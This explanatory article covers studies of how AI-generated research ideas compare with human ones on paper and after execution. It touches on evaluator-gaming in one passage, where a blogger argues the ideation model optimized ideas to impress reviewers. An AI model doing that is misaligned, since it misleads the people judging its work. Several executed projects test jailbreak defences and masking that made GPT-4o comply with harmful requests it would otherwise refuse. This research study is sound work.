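# The ideation–execution gap: how AI-generated research ideas fare once they are carried out

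## How AI and human research ideas were first compared on paper

The ideation–execution gap is the difference between how good a research idea looks as a written proposal and how good it looks after someone has carried it out. To measure it, researchers ask reviewers to score the idea from 1 to 10 based on the proposal alone (the ideation score). They later ask for a score of the finished project, with its code and paper (the execution score), and subtract the ideation score from it. A negative result means that the idea scored lower after it was carried out.

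The term "ideation–execution gap" comes from a Stanford University group that works on language models, which are AI systems trained on text to produce text, including research proposals and code. In 2024 the group found that expert reviewers rated a language model's ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas. In 2025 it had researchers carry out a sample of the ideas, and the AI ideas' scores fell much more than the human ideas' scores.

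Both experiments bear on whether anyone can judge an AI-generated research idea before trying it. This matters because a language model can write thousands of proposals for little money, but testing even one properly takes a person a lot of work. If expert readers can pick out the good proposals, most of the others won't need to be tested.

Earlier comparisons of AI and human research ideas mostly took shortcuts by using only a handful of reviewers, very short ideas, or another language model as the judge. For their 2024 paper *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto instead recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Yang and Hashimoto expected to find no difference between human and AI ideas, while Si expected the AI ideas to be better.

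The study covered only prompting research, which looks for better ways to word or structure a language model's input. The best-known technique is chain-of-thought prompting, where the user gets the model to write out its reasoning step by step. Prompting projects need little hardware, so other people could later carry the ideas out, but the results may not transfer to fields with slower or more expensive experiments. The study used seven topics from recent conferences' calls for papers: bias, coding, safety, multilinguality, factuality, mathematics and uncertainty (roughly, whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy).

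### The ideation agent

The AI ideas came from an ideation agent, a program built around Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Si and colleagues kept the agent simple because they wanted to measure what current models could do rather than demonstrate a sophisticated agent.

Given a topic, the agent's model first wrote queries for Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, and used the results to write more queries, collecting up to 120 papers. It then scored each paper on its relevance, whether it contained computational experiments, and how likely it was to inspire new projects.

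The model then generated 4,000 short "seed" ideas for each topic. Each prompt contained ten papers drawn at random from the top of the list, some worked examples of good ideas, and the titles of the model's earlier ideas, with an instruction not to repeat them. The researchers assumed that most of the ideas would be poor but that a large enough set would contain a few good ones.

The agent often repeated ideas despite being instructed not to. To find duplicates, it converted each idea into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computed the cosine similarity between pairs of vectors. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 when they point the same way. Si and colleagues treated any pair scoring above 0.8 as duplicates, which left about 200 of the 4,000 ideas. The share of new ideas fell with each batch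 and the total number of unique ideas levelled off, so generating twice as many would probably have added little.

The remaining step was to rank the proposals. Language models were bad at scoring individual papers but better at choosing between two. The researchers tested this on 1,200 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference, after rewriting them as proposals. Shown one accepted and one rejected submission, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. The agent therefore ran a Swiss tournament, a format used in chess. In each of five rounds, it compared each proposal with another that had a similar total score, and the winner gained a point.

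Among the ICLR submissions, the ten ranked highest had an average review score of 6.42, compared with 4.69 for the ten ranked lowest. This gap somewhat overstates the ranker's performance, because the researchers chose five rounds after seeing that five gave the widest gap on these same papers.

### The human experts and the controls

The human ideas came from 49 researchers, mostly PhD students, at 26 institutions. Each had ten days to write one idea and received $300, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best. On average, they had published 12 papers and spent five and a half hours on the task. Seventy-nine reviewers, 24 of whom had also written ideas, produced 298 reviews without knowing which ideas were AI-generated. Each idea got two to four reviews, and each review took about half an hour.

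Each human writer chose a topic and the agent supplied an idea on the same one. Otherwise, if the model had preferred safer topics, reviewers might have marked it down for that. All the proposals followed a common template with a problem statement, a motivation, a method, a step-by-step experiment plan, test cases and a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote them in a single style, and Si checked every human proposal by hand to make sure that no content had been lost. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI proposals from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Despite the common template, the AI proposals were longer, averaging 1,186 words, compared with 902 for the human ones.

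Si and colleagues did not fully trust the automatic ranker, so Si created a third set by picking 49 ideas by hand from the agent's output. Only 17 of them were also among the ranker's choices.

### What the reviewers preferred

Reviewers scored each proposal on novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness (how well they thought the method would beat existing ones) and overall quality. These are the averages when each idea counts once:

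| Measure | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas, reranked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.86 | 5.62 | 5.78 |
| Excitement | 4.56 | 5.18 | 5.45 |
| Feasibility | 6.53 | 6.30 | 6.41 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.10 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| Overall | 4.69 | 4.83 | 5.32 |

The AI ideas' advantage in novelty is the best-supported result. It is statistically significant in this per-idea analysis, even after correcting for testing several measures at once. It also holds in a per-review analysis, which has more data because it counts every review as a separate data point, but treats two reviews of the same idea as unrelated. A third test compared each reviewer's scores for AI ideas with the same reviewer's scores for human ideas, to rule out the possibility that AI ideas had gone to more lenient reviewers. The AI ideas scored 0.94 points higher on novelty in that test.

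The evidence for differences on the other measures is weaker. The hand-picked AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ones on excitement, but the ranker's own picks did not in the per-idea analysis. Neither AI set differed reliably from the human set on feasibility or expected effectiveness. With only 49 ideas in each set, though, the experiment could have missed a modest difference on either.

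Reviewers also seem to have given little weight to feasibility. The overall score correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). One AI proposal, "Linguistic Pivot Constellation", described a way to help language models with dialects and languages that have little training data. It averaged 6.7 overall, a high score in this study, even though one reviewer could not work out how to compute the weighted sum in one of its central steps. Reviewers often complained that the AI ideas were vague in this way, used unsuitable datasets, or left out baselines (the existing methods that a new one has to beat). They tended to criticize the human ideas as small variations on known techniques, though ones that would probably work.

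On average, the human writers ranked their submissions at about the top 43% of their own past ideas, and 37 of the 49 had thought of theirs on the spot. The agent submitted between 4 and 11 ideas per topic, chosen from roughly 200 distinct ones. The study therefore compared the agent's best ideas with something close to a researcher's median idea. That is a fair test of what an expert produces at ten days' notice, but it doesn't show how the agent would do against ideas that researchers had chosen to spend a year on.

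Reviewers disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves and used one half to find the top and bottom quarter of ideas. The other half put those ideas on the same side 56.1% of the time, where chance is 50%. The same measure gives 66.0% for an experiment at the NeurIPS conference in 2021 and 71.9% for the ICLR submissions, where reviewers had finished papers with results. Noise like this mostly averages out over 49 ideas, so the difference in novelty between the groups can still be real. It doesn't average out for a single idea, and somebody deciding which AI proposal to try is relying on the scores of single ideas.

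### Were the novel ideas new?

A reviewer with half an hour can report that an idea is unfamiliar, but somebody may still have published it. In the Stanford study, 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers to argue that a proposal was not novel. Gupta and Pruthi (2025) thought such checks were not enough. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, they asked 13 experts to search for earlier work resembling the ideas instead of rating the ideas themselves.

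The experts reviewed 50 AI-written research documents and judged 24% to be plagiarised. The figure is 36% if the plagiarism claims that Gupta and Pruthi could not verify are included. The documents included the four AI proposals that Si and colleagues had published in full, two of which the experts judged to be plagiarised. Gupta and Pruthi's paper won an outstanding paper award at ACL, a leading conference in the field, and Si's team does not appear to have published a reply. On AI plagiarism more broadly, Beel (2025), who has studied an automated research system called the AI Scientist, described a community in which some fear plagiarism and others see only incremental overlap.

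This weakens the 2024 result less than the 24% figure suggests, because the experts searched for sources only in AI-generated documents, as Pruthi acknowledges in slides about the work. For human-written papers, the two authors instead looked for signs of plagiarism in ordinary peer reviews, and reviewers asked to score a paper will find fewer copied sources than people told to hunt for them. Some of the human proposals would presumably have failed the same search. The 24% figure is therefore not evidence that AI ideas are less original than human ones, though it does undercut any claim that the AI ideas were new in an absolute sense. It is safest to read the 2024 scores as a measure of how unfamiliar the ideas seemed to experts, and on that measure the AI ideas still scored higher.

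### A narrow range of ideas

Newer evidence suggests that the agent's repetitiveness was not limited to one 2024 model. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, took 11,683 published papers from machine learning and the natural sciences and identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired each one. They gave nine language models the titles and abstracts of those works and asked for a new idea. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine, then sorted all the human and AI ideas by the kind of gap they addressed and the kind of method they used.

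Depending on the model, 47.1% to 64.2% of AI ideas started from the premise that two separate lines of work should be connected, compared with 12.1% of human ideas. Merging or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 22.5% to 38.7% of AI ideas and 5.1% of human ones. Human researchers more often replaced one faulty component or separated two things that earlier work had treated as one. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to the human pattern of gaps, but more than a third of its ideas would still have had to change category to match it. Giving models summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts did not help.

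Some of this difference may come from the study's design. The human ideas came from published papers, so they had already been through failed attempts, advice from colleagues and peer review, whereas each model answered once from a few abstracts. But that can't easily explain why models from different companies produce similar ideas. For the same source papers, ideas from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were closer to each other than either was to the human idea.

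It is less clear whether models produce more varied ideas when they reason at length before answering. When Chen and colleagues turned reasoning on in two models, both produced a narrower range of ideas; in Qwen3-8B, the share of "connect these two fields" ideas rose from 49.7% to 71.1%. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, reports the opposite from a survey in which 6,749 scientists rated AI ideas derived from their own papers. Reasoning models ranged more widely than models without reasoning, which produced a small set of similar ideas. The two results are not strictly in conflict, since Chen and colleagues compared each model with itself and Evans compared different kinds of model, but they suggest that more reasoning may not fix the problem.

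In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) suggest where the shortfall lies. They had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature as it stood in 2025 and compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the human communities on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

### AI judges of novelty

In 2024, language models did not work as a replacement for human reviewers, who are slow and disagree with each other. Si and colleagues tried five AI judges on their own collection of ideas, and accuracy at separating the top quarter from the bottom quarter ranged from 43.3% to 53.3%. The best judge was the agent's own ranker, which had reached 71.4% on conference submissions. Many systems that generate ideas now use a language model to filter or grade their output.

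Models are much better now, but they still judge novelty unreliably. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested six newer models as judges. For ideas known to be novel, they used ICLR 2026 submissions that had scored near the top of their area and whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed. They paired these either with rejected submissions that reviewers had called unoriginal or with ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written in one pass without access to the literature.

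Small changes in the prompt's wording had large effects. One version told the judge that conference reviewers had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not. A second version didn't mention reviewers and simply asked which idea was novel. On pairs that included an AI idea, switching from the first version to the second lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, to below chance, and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. On pairs of human ideas, the same switch lowered its accuracy by only about 7 points, so a developer who had tested the judge only on human papers would have thought it fairly stable.

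Giving judges related papers helped some models by up to 16 points but didn't help others. A judge built on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, with unlimited web searches, cost ten times as much as Claude Opus 4.6 with five abstracts and did worse.

Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that every AI-written idea was less novel than the conference paper it was paired with, which is open to objection. A computer science professor who checked 30 pairs, mostly ones the strongest judge had got wrong, sided with the human idea every time. Even if the assumption is sometimes wrong, a judge that picks one idea under the first wording and the other under the second is wrong once. This instability also affects claims of progress. When Sternlicht and colleagues used AI judges to compare the ideas of a stronger and a weaker model, changing only the prompt reversed between a quarter and a third of the verdicts on average.

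Part of the trouble may lie between a model's reasoning and its final answer. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, found that models give reasons much like those of human experts but reach markedly different verdicts. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) addresses this by estimating novelty from the model's internal activity while it reasons and feeding that estimate into the final answer. This improved performance by 22.3% on average over strong baselines. Evans took a more direct approach and trained a fairly small model on the scientists' ratings. It beat leading general-purpose models by up to 27% and matched the consistency of human peer reviewers, though that consistency may be low, since it was only 56.1% in the Stanford study.

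## The experiment that carried the ideas out

Experts and AI judges had both struggled to rate written proposals, so the Stanford group's next study tested the ideas by carrying them out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers turn 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas from the 2024 study into finished projects. Other groups had tested AI-generated ideas before, but only one or two at a time, which is too few for a statistical comparison. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2026.

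### How the study worked

The group recruited researchers to carry out the ideas, called executors, through social media, conferences and direct contact, and interviewed them to check that they were qualified and committed. Each executor named the topics they preferred from the original seven. The group then gave them a random idea from one of those topics without telling them whether a person or a model had written it. If the executors had chosen their own ideas, they would probably have taken the most promising ones.

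Each executor had three months to run the proposed experiments, write a paper of at least four pages and hand over the code. They worked 103 hours on average and earned $20 an hour, plus a $600 bonus for finishing. Testing one idea therefore cost about $2,700 in pay, plus computing and reviews. Executors could keep their projects and publish them, and several did.

Executors could not make substantial changes to the proposed method, because the study would then have tested their ideas instead of the assigned ones. They could change details of the experiment, such as the datasets or baselines. They had to list every change they wanted to make, and the researchers checked each list.

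Of the 66 people who started, 23 did not finish. One had an idea so vague that they had to invent parts of the method, and the researchers ended that project. Si and colleagues say the others left for personal reasons, but do not report how many of them had AI ideas. This omission is a small weakness, because random assignment keeps the comparison fair only if people are equally likely to give up on both kinds of idea.

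Another 58 researchers then reviewed the projects. They wrote 181 reviews, four or five per project, and spent an average of 52.5 minutes on each. They saw both the paper and the code. They scored novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, as reviewers had in 2024, but scored soundness (whether the method and experiments were technically correct) instead of feasibility. Their instructions were to judge each paper as a short conference submission, with an overall score of 6 just above the threshold for acceptance.

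The reviewers were not supposed to know where the ideas came from. Two of the example papers in the study's appendix reveal the source, since one credits the AI agent in its acknowledgements and the other thanks the person who contributed the idea. The executors were not supposed to know the source while they worked either, so they probably added those lines after the reviews.

Two extra scores served as a check on the executors. Reviewers rated how faithfully each project followed the original idea, with averages of 6.48 out of 10 for human ideas and 6.42 for AI ideas. Code quality averaged 3.58 out of 5 for both. The AI ideas therefore probably did not go to worse programmers. But the executors of human ideas worked longer, averaging 112.6 hours against 93.7, and some of that time may have gone into better experiments. Si and colleagues attribute the difference in hours to the small sample.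 The executors of AI ideas said they knew their topics slightly better.

The study is also as narrow in scope as the 2024 one. Both cover only ideas about prompting, and a single 2024 model generated all the AI ideas. Because only one person carried out each idea, a project's score depends partly on that person's skill and luck.

### The size of the gap

For each idea, the gap is its execution score minus the ideation score that Si and colleagues had collected in 2024. Averaging the gaps within each group and subtracting one average from the other gives the extra fall of the AI ideas. For effectiveness, the figures are:

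- AI ideas: 4.125 − 6.003 ≈ −1.88
- Human ideas: 4.782 − 4.833 ≈ −0.05
- Extra fall of the AI ideas: −0.05 − (−1.88) = 1.83

Reviewers scored the finished projects for effectiveness on a scale where a 6 means noticeable improvements over existing methods on some tests, a 5 means mixed results, and a 3 means the method mostly matched existing ones. Reviewers had expected the AI ideas to bring noticeable improvements, but the typical result fell between mixed and no better than existing methods. The human ideas produced roughly mixed results, as reviewers had expected.

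The table gives the average scores before and after execution, with the gap in brackets. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large between the two groups' gaps if there were no real difference. Si and colleagues corrected the p-values for testing several measures at once, and those below 0.05 count as significant.

| Measure | Human ideas | AI ideas | Extra fall of AI ideas | p-value |
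|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 (−0.01) | 5.78 → 4.73 (−1.05) | 1.04 | 0.025 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 (+0.08) | 5.65 → 3.90 (−1.76) | 1.84 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 (−0.05) | 6.00 → 4.13 (−1.88) | 1.83 | 0.003 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 (−0.63) | 5.38 → 3.41 (−1.98) | 1.35 | 0.004 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas kept their scores on three measures but lost 0.63 points on the fourth, the overall score. A major conference would have rejected an average project from either group.

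The AI ideas' scores fell further than the human ideas' scores, and the difference equals the AI ideas' lead before execution plus the human ideas' lead after it. For effectiveness, the difference is 1.17 + 0.66 = 1.83, and the loss of the AI ideas' early lead accounts for nearly two-thirds of it. That loss accounts for more than half of the difference on every measure, so the AI ideas would still have fallen much further if both groups had finished level.

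This also helps to explain why 43 projects were enough for a clear result. Si and colleagues give a different reason, that subtracting an idea's earlier score removes the differences in quality between ideas. That would work if ideas with high ideation scores also tended to get high execution scores, but they hardly did. The correlations between the two scores ranged from −0.32 to 0.21, depending on the measure and the group. The lowest was for excitement about AI ideas, where the proposals that had excited reviewers most tended to become the less exciting projects. With only 24 AI ideas, that correlation could easily be chance. Still, the ideation scores in this sample were close to useless for predicting which projects would turn out well.

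### Whether the human ideas finished ahead

The AI ideas could have fallen further without ending up worse. After execution, the human ideas had higher averages on every measure, which reverses the order from 2024, but the evidence for this reversal is much weaker than the evidence for the larger fall. It depends on what counts as one data point:

| Measure after execution | Human ideas | AI ideas | p-value, per review | p-value, per idea |
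|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.93 | 4.73 | 0.21 | 0.586 |
| Excitement | 4.52 | 3.90 | 0.01 | 0.175 |
| Effectiveness | 4.84 | 4.12 | 0.01 | 0.266 |
| Soundness | 5.38 | 4.73 | 0.01 | not listed |
| Overall | 4.00 | 3.41 | 0.01 | 0.175 |

The averages here count every review once, so they differ slightly from those in the previous table, where every idea counts once.

When Si and colleagues treated each of the 181 reviews as a data point, the human ideas scored significantly higher on every measure except novelty, where the difference was not significant. When they treated each of the 43 ideas as a data point, they found no significant difference on any measure.

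The two analyses disagree mainly because the per-review one treats reviews of the same project as unrelated. If a method fails, four reviewers who read about it will probably all give it a low score for effectiveness, but they are reacting to one failed experiment. Counting it four times makes the averages look more precise than they are. The per-idea analysis is more cautious, and it is also better suited to a claim about ideas in general, which depends on how many ideas the researchers tested. The larger drop in the AI ideas' scores was statistically significant under this stricter kind of test.

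Another difference is that the per-review tests were one-sided, checking only whether AI ideas scored lower, while the per-idea tests checked for a difference in either direction. A one-sided test gives half the p-value of a two-sided test when the difference goes the expected way. But doubling 0.01 gives only 0.02, so this choice doesn't explain the disagreement.

Before the study, Si and colleagues pre-registered their hypothesis that human and AI ideas would differ significantly in their execution scores. They put this prediction on record so that they could not later pick whichever analysis looked best. Given the mixed evidence, they say they did not have enough statistical power to confirm it, meaning that the sample was too small to detect a modest difference reliably. The lack of confirmation does not show that human and AI ideas are equal, and the averages lean towards the human ideas.

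The paper's abstract mentions the "flip in rankings" but not this caveat, so someone who reads only the abstract could easily take the reversal as established. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which lays out the study as a chain of questions, results and inferences, notes that the reversal in effectiveness was not significant per idea. The experiment established that the AI ideas lost the lead they had before they were carried out. It is plausible that they also fell behind, but 43 projects are too few to establish that.

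### An AI idea that failed

One of the 24 AI ideas, "Differential Confidence Mapping", was meant to stop language models from being overconfident. The agent proposed showing a model pairs of questions and asking which it was more confident of answering correctly. In the proposal's example, the model compares "What is the capital of France?" with a question about the country's third-largest city. Many such comparisons would produce a map of where the model is more and less confident. The method would then adjust the model's confidence in a new answer based on where the question belongs on the map.

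In 2024, reviewers gave the proposal 6.0 for novelty, 6.0 for excitement, 5.0 for expected effectiveness and 5.3 overall. These were respectable scores for that study.

The proposal did not specify how the map should change the confidence score, so the executor had to work out a formula. The executor took questions from several standard datasets, had one model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) write harder or slightly altered versions, and asked another (GPT-4o) to compare them. The adjustment was:

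adjusted confidence = stated confidence − e^(−αd)

Here d is the distance from the new question to the nearest question on the map, and α controls how quickly the correction fades with distance. The executor set α to around 1,000, so the correction is already below 0.01 at a distance of 0.005. The formula therefore lowers the model's confidence most for questions almost identical to ones on the map and barely changes it for the rest. A final step fitted a simple curve to turn the adjusted confidence into a probability of being right.

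One baseline fitted the same kind of curve to the model's stated confidence without using a map. At the best setting of α, the new method and this baseline were both 81.4% accurate. The average mismatch between confidence and accuracy was 0.006 for the new method and 0.004 for the baseline, where lower is better. The results may well be similar because the correction was close to zero for most questions. Another baseline, which asked GPT-4o each question several times and used the level of agreement as its confidence, was slightly more accurate at 81.8%.

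The method did better on a test that let the model decline the questions it was least sure about, scoring 0.8 compared with 0.7 and 0.5 for the baselines. But it had scored only 0.6 with α at 1,000 and rose to 0.8 with α at 1,100, so the advantage may come from tuning.

Reviewers of the finished project gave it 2.3 for effectiveness and 2.3 overall, close to a strong rejection. The excitement score fell to 3.5, but the novelty score rose slightly to 6.3, so reviewers still thought the idea was new after seeing that it brought little benefit.

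### The other published examples

"Differential Confidence Mapping" is not typical. Si and colleagues published eight projects in full, which they say they selected at random, and this one had the largest fall in overall score:

| Idea | Source | Overall score | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential Confidence Mapping | AI | 5.3 → 2.3 | 5.0 → 2.3 |
| Conceptual Pivot Prompting | AI | 6.0 → 4.0 | 6.0 → 4.5 |
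| Adaptive Contextual Pruning | AI | 6.0 → 5.0 | 5.0 → 4.8 |
| Adversarial Scenario Extrapolation | AI | 5.0 → 4.8 | 5.0 → 6.5 |
| Adaptive Semantic Masking | AI | 4.0 → 4.5 | 5.5 → 5.8 |
| Abstaining With Multilingual Knowledge | Human | 6.5 → 4.0 | 5.0 → 5.8 |
| Self-improving Memory | Human | 4.0 → 3.0 | 3.0 → 2.6 |
| Compound system for unlearning | Human | 4.5 → 5.3 | 4.0 → 7.0 |

The five AI examples lost an average of about 1.1 points overall, compared with 2.0 for all 24 AI ideas, so anyone who looked only at these eight projects would underestimate the gap.

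The most effective project, which came from a human idea, made a model act as if it had forgotten dangerous knowledge. One component detected questions on forbidden topics and another deflected them. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology fell from 70.9% to 26.3%, close to guessing, while accuracy on a general knowledge test fell only from 61.3% to 58.4%.

Some human ideas failed too. "Self-improving Memory" was meant to make a model better at mathematics by splitting problems into parts and looking up similar parts it had already solved. On a set of competition problems, it lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 58% to 43%. The human idea about multilingual knowledge, which has a model decline to answer when its answers in different languages disagree, had the second-largest fall in overall score of the eight. Its effectiveness score rose, but its novelty score fell from 6.5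 to 4.4.

The AI idea "Adversarial Scenario Extrapolation" worked better than reviewers had predicted. Before answering a request, the model works out how the request could be part of an attack and plans a defence. The executor tested this on 20,000 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training. Unsafe answers from Meta's Llama 3.3 fell from 11,981 to 662, but responses took four times as long.

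"Adaptive Semantic Masking", another AI-generated idea for defending models, replaces the harmful words in a request with a blank. It protected a weak model, Vicuna-7B, cutting the success rate of generic harmful requests by 60–79%. With GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 0% to 13%, because the model could fill in the missing words and sometimes complied with requests it would otherwise have refused. The executor reported both results and presented masking both as a defence for weak models and as a way to find weaknesses in strong ones. The project scored half a point higher overall than the proposal.

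## Why the AI ideas lost more in the second review

The simplest explanation for the larger drop in the AI ideas' scores is that the ideas were weaker than they looked on paper. But the people who carried out the ideas could also have made them worse, the second group of reviewers could have applied a different standard, or the 24 AI proposals could have received unusually generous scores in the first review. The published figures are detailed enough for at least a rough check of each possibility.

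### Changes during execution

Si and colleagues counted every change the executors made to the original plans. Human ideas averaged 2.9 changes and AI ideas 3.1, and none of the changes broke the rule against altering the core method.

The AI and human ideas differed more in the kinds of changes executors made than in the total number. Executors made 13 changes of metric (how an experiment measures success) across the 24 AI ideas and 5 across the 19 human ones. They made 7 changes to the wording of prompts for the AI ideas and 13 for the human ones.

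Executors made several changes to the AI ideas to fix mistakes. "Contrastive Semantic Pivot Prompting" called for a set of ethical dilemmas that does not exist. "Entropy-Guided Prompt Mutation" included a baseline that needs access to a model's inner workings, which commercial models don't allow. "Neuro-Symbolic Vernacular Parsing" left out the obvious comparison with simply prompting a language model to do the task, so the executor added it.

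Thane, a commenter on the LessWrong forum, argues that such repairs made the AI ideas look better than they were. Human authors would probably have made the same corrections while working on their own projects, but a 2024 model probably couldn't have. If so, the AI ideas would have lost even more in the second review without the repairs. This is plausible for the missing dataset but less clear for the added baselines, because a stronger baseline makes a new method look worse.

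Replacing human raters with a language model was one kind of change that clearly did hurt. The plan for the AI idea "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" was to recruit native speakers and cultural experts to rate a model's answers. This was a major reason for the idea's high excitement score in 2024, when one reviewer wrote that the analysis "could be a major contribution of this work". The executor used a language model as the judge instead, to save time and money. A reviewer of the finished project then complained that, without human ratings, it was hard to tell whether the answers had really improved.

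Six AI ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way, and no human ideas did, so Si and colleagues repeated their analysis without those six. The AI ideas' scores still fell more than the human ideas' scores. The difference grew slightly on all four measures, for example from 1.83 to 1.87 points for effectiveness and from 1.84 to 1.92 for excitement, and stayed statistically significant on all of them.

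The extra fall can only have grown because the six excluded ideas had lost less than the other AI ideas. Working backwards from the published averages, the effectiveness scores of those six fell by about 1.75 points, compared with 1.92 for the remaining 18. These figures provide no evidence that the lost evaluations explain any of the gap, although Si and colleagues conclude that they explain a small fraction of it.

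### The executors and the timing

The people who executed AI ideas worked about 19 fewer hours on average than those who executed human ideas. That time might have been enough to add some of the baselines and analysis that reviewers found lacking. But a bad idea can also cause the shorter hours, since a method that plainly fails leaves less to follow up.

The people who carried out the AI ideas were in some respects slightly better prepared. They rated their familiarity with the topic at 3.4 out of 5, compared with 2.9 for those who carried out the human ideas. Their median number of papers was 11, compared with 5, although the averages were almost equal. Differences between the two groups therefore seem unlikely to explain much of the gap.

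The effect of the 23 dropouts is harder to assess. People may be more likely to abandon a project that is going badly, which would make the finished projects better than the typical assigned one. The study would then have understated the gap if this happened more often with AI ideas, or overstated it if it happened more often with human ideas.

Timing could have affected the novelty scores. The first round of reviews ended by September 2024, but reviewers of the finished projects could count anything published before December as existing work. Prompting research moves quickly, so someone may have published a similar method in between. However, the same cut-off applied to the human ideas, and their novelty scores fell by only 0.01 points. The cut-off could explain the drop in the AI ideas' scores only if other researchers had published similar work more often for the AI ideas than for the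 human ones. That is possible, since different models tend to suggest similar ideas, but the study did not test it.

### What the reviewers could see

Si and colleagues' preferred explanation is that the two groups of reviewers were judging different things. To test this, they sorted the reviewers' comments from both rounds into ten categories:

- novelty and motivation
- significance or impact
- technical flaws in the method
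- experiment design
- comparison with baselines
- further analysis, including ablations (tests that remove one part of a method to see whether it matters)
- feasibility and cost
- measured performance
- how widely the method applies
- missing details or bad writing

Reviewers of the proposals rarely discussed the details of the experiments, and many assumed that the method would work. One wrote of the AI idea "Conceptual Pivot Prompting" that "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper", but added that the method might well be ineffective. In the second review, almost every reviewer considered the results. One gave another AI idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", a low overall score because it did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.

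The scores fit this account. Expected effectiveness correlated with the overall score at 0.64 across the 2024 proposals, and measured effectiveness correlated with it at 0.65 across the finished projects. Effectiveness seems to have mattered about as much to reviewers in both rounds, but only the second group had measured results to judge it by.

Poor results probably explain only part of the drop. Changes in an idea's overall score correlated more strongly with changes in its excitement score (0.86) and novelty score (0.81) than with changes in its effectiveness score (0.64). Reviewers may have found the ideas less original once they saw them worked out. They may also have given disappointing projects lower scores on every measure.

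At least some reviewers in the first group noticed missing baselines, high costs and similar weaknesses, so Si and colleagues go too far when they say that the group almost entirely overlooked them. Their earlier paper reported complaints about baselines, datasets and heavy demands on resources. One reviewer warned that ratings by native speakers or cultural experts could take a lot of time and money. But the scores hardly reflected these problems, since feasibility had almost no correlation with the overall score.

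The larger difficulty is that the human ideas went through the same change of review but kept their scores on three of the four measures. The fact that reviewers saw the results can explain the gap only if the AI ideas had more hidden weaknesses than the human ones. The sorted comments don't show whether they did, because they compare the two rounds of review, not AI ideas with human ideas.

The blogger Zvi gives a plausible reason why AI ideas would have more hidden weaknesses. In *AI #123*, he argues that the model was largely optimizing for what would impress an evaluator, so its ideas looked better than the human ones without being better. He also objects to the name "ideation–execution gap", which can suggest that AI had better ideas and then carried them out badly. People carried out all the ideas, so he calls it a gap between perception and performance.

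The way the agent chose its proposals supports part of this argument. Its ranker, which the researchers had tested against conference reviewers' decisions, picked the best of about 200 ideas per topic, while each human writer submitted one. The AI proposals were therefore selected much more heavily for how they read, and a proposal can read well even if its method doesn't work.

Text alone can also mislead a judge when no AI-generated topic or method is competing with a human one. In a small blind study, *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* took 26 ideas that researchers had carried out and paired each with an untested rewrite. A judge who saw only the final text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and access to related papers did not prevent this. Some of the rewrites may have been better, but an idea's rating can evidently rise without new evidence that it works.

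### Regression to the mean

Some of the fall in scores might have happened even if nobody had carried out the ideas, because of regression to the mean. When people pick items with unusually high scores, some of those scores are high partly by luck, such as when a proposal happens to get two generous reviewers, so the next set of scores tends to be closer to average. Unusually low scores tend to rise for the same reason.

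Regression to the mean often misleads researchers who compare measurements before and after an event. *Regression to the mean continues to confuse people* (Gelman, 2018) discusses a health programme for older lesbian women. Its evaluators had concluded that it was effective, but Halliday and colleagues objected that the evaluation had not allowed for regression to the mean. If people join a programme when their health is unusually poor, they will on average improve somewhat even without it.

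The 24 AI ideas in the execution study had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness in 2024, above the averages of 5.48 for all 49 of the ranker's picks and 5.57 for all 49 hand-picked AI ideas. The 19 executed human ideas had averaged 4.83, below the average of 5.10 for all 49 human ideas. Regression to the mean would therefore lower the AI scores and raise the human ones.

A rough correction is to replace the starting scores of the executed ideas with the averages for the full sets. This is a back-of-the-envelope calculation from the two papers' averages, not an analysis by Si and colleagues. For effectiveness, it goes as follows:

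- AI lead on paper, full sets: 5.48 − 5.10 = 0.38 (ranker's picks) or 5.57 − 5.10 = 0.47 (hand-picked)
- Human lead after execution: 4.782 − 4.125 ≈ 0.66
- Corrected extra fall of the AI ideas: 0.38 + 0.66 = 1.04, or 0.47 + 0.66 = 1.13

The same steps give these figures for all four measures:

| Measure | Extra fall as reported | Corrected, ranker's picks | Corrected, hand-picked |
|---|---|---|---|
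| Novelty | 1.04 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| Excitement | 1.84 | 1.21 | 1.48 |
| Effectiveness | 1.83 | 1.04 | 1.13 |
| Overall | 1.35 | 0.70 | 1.19 |

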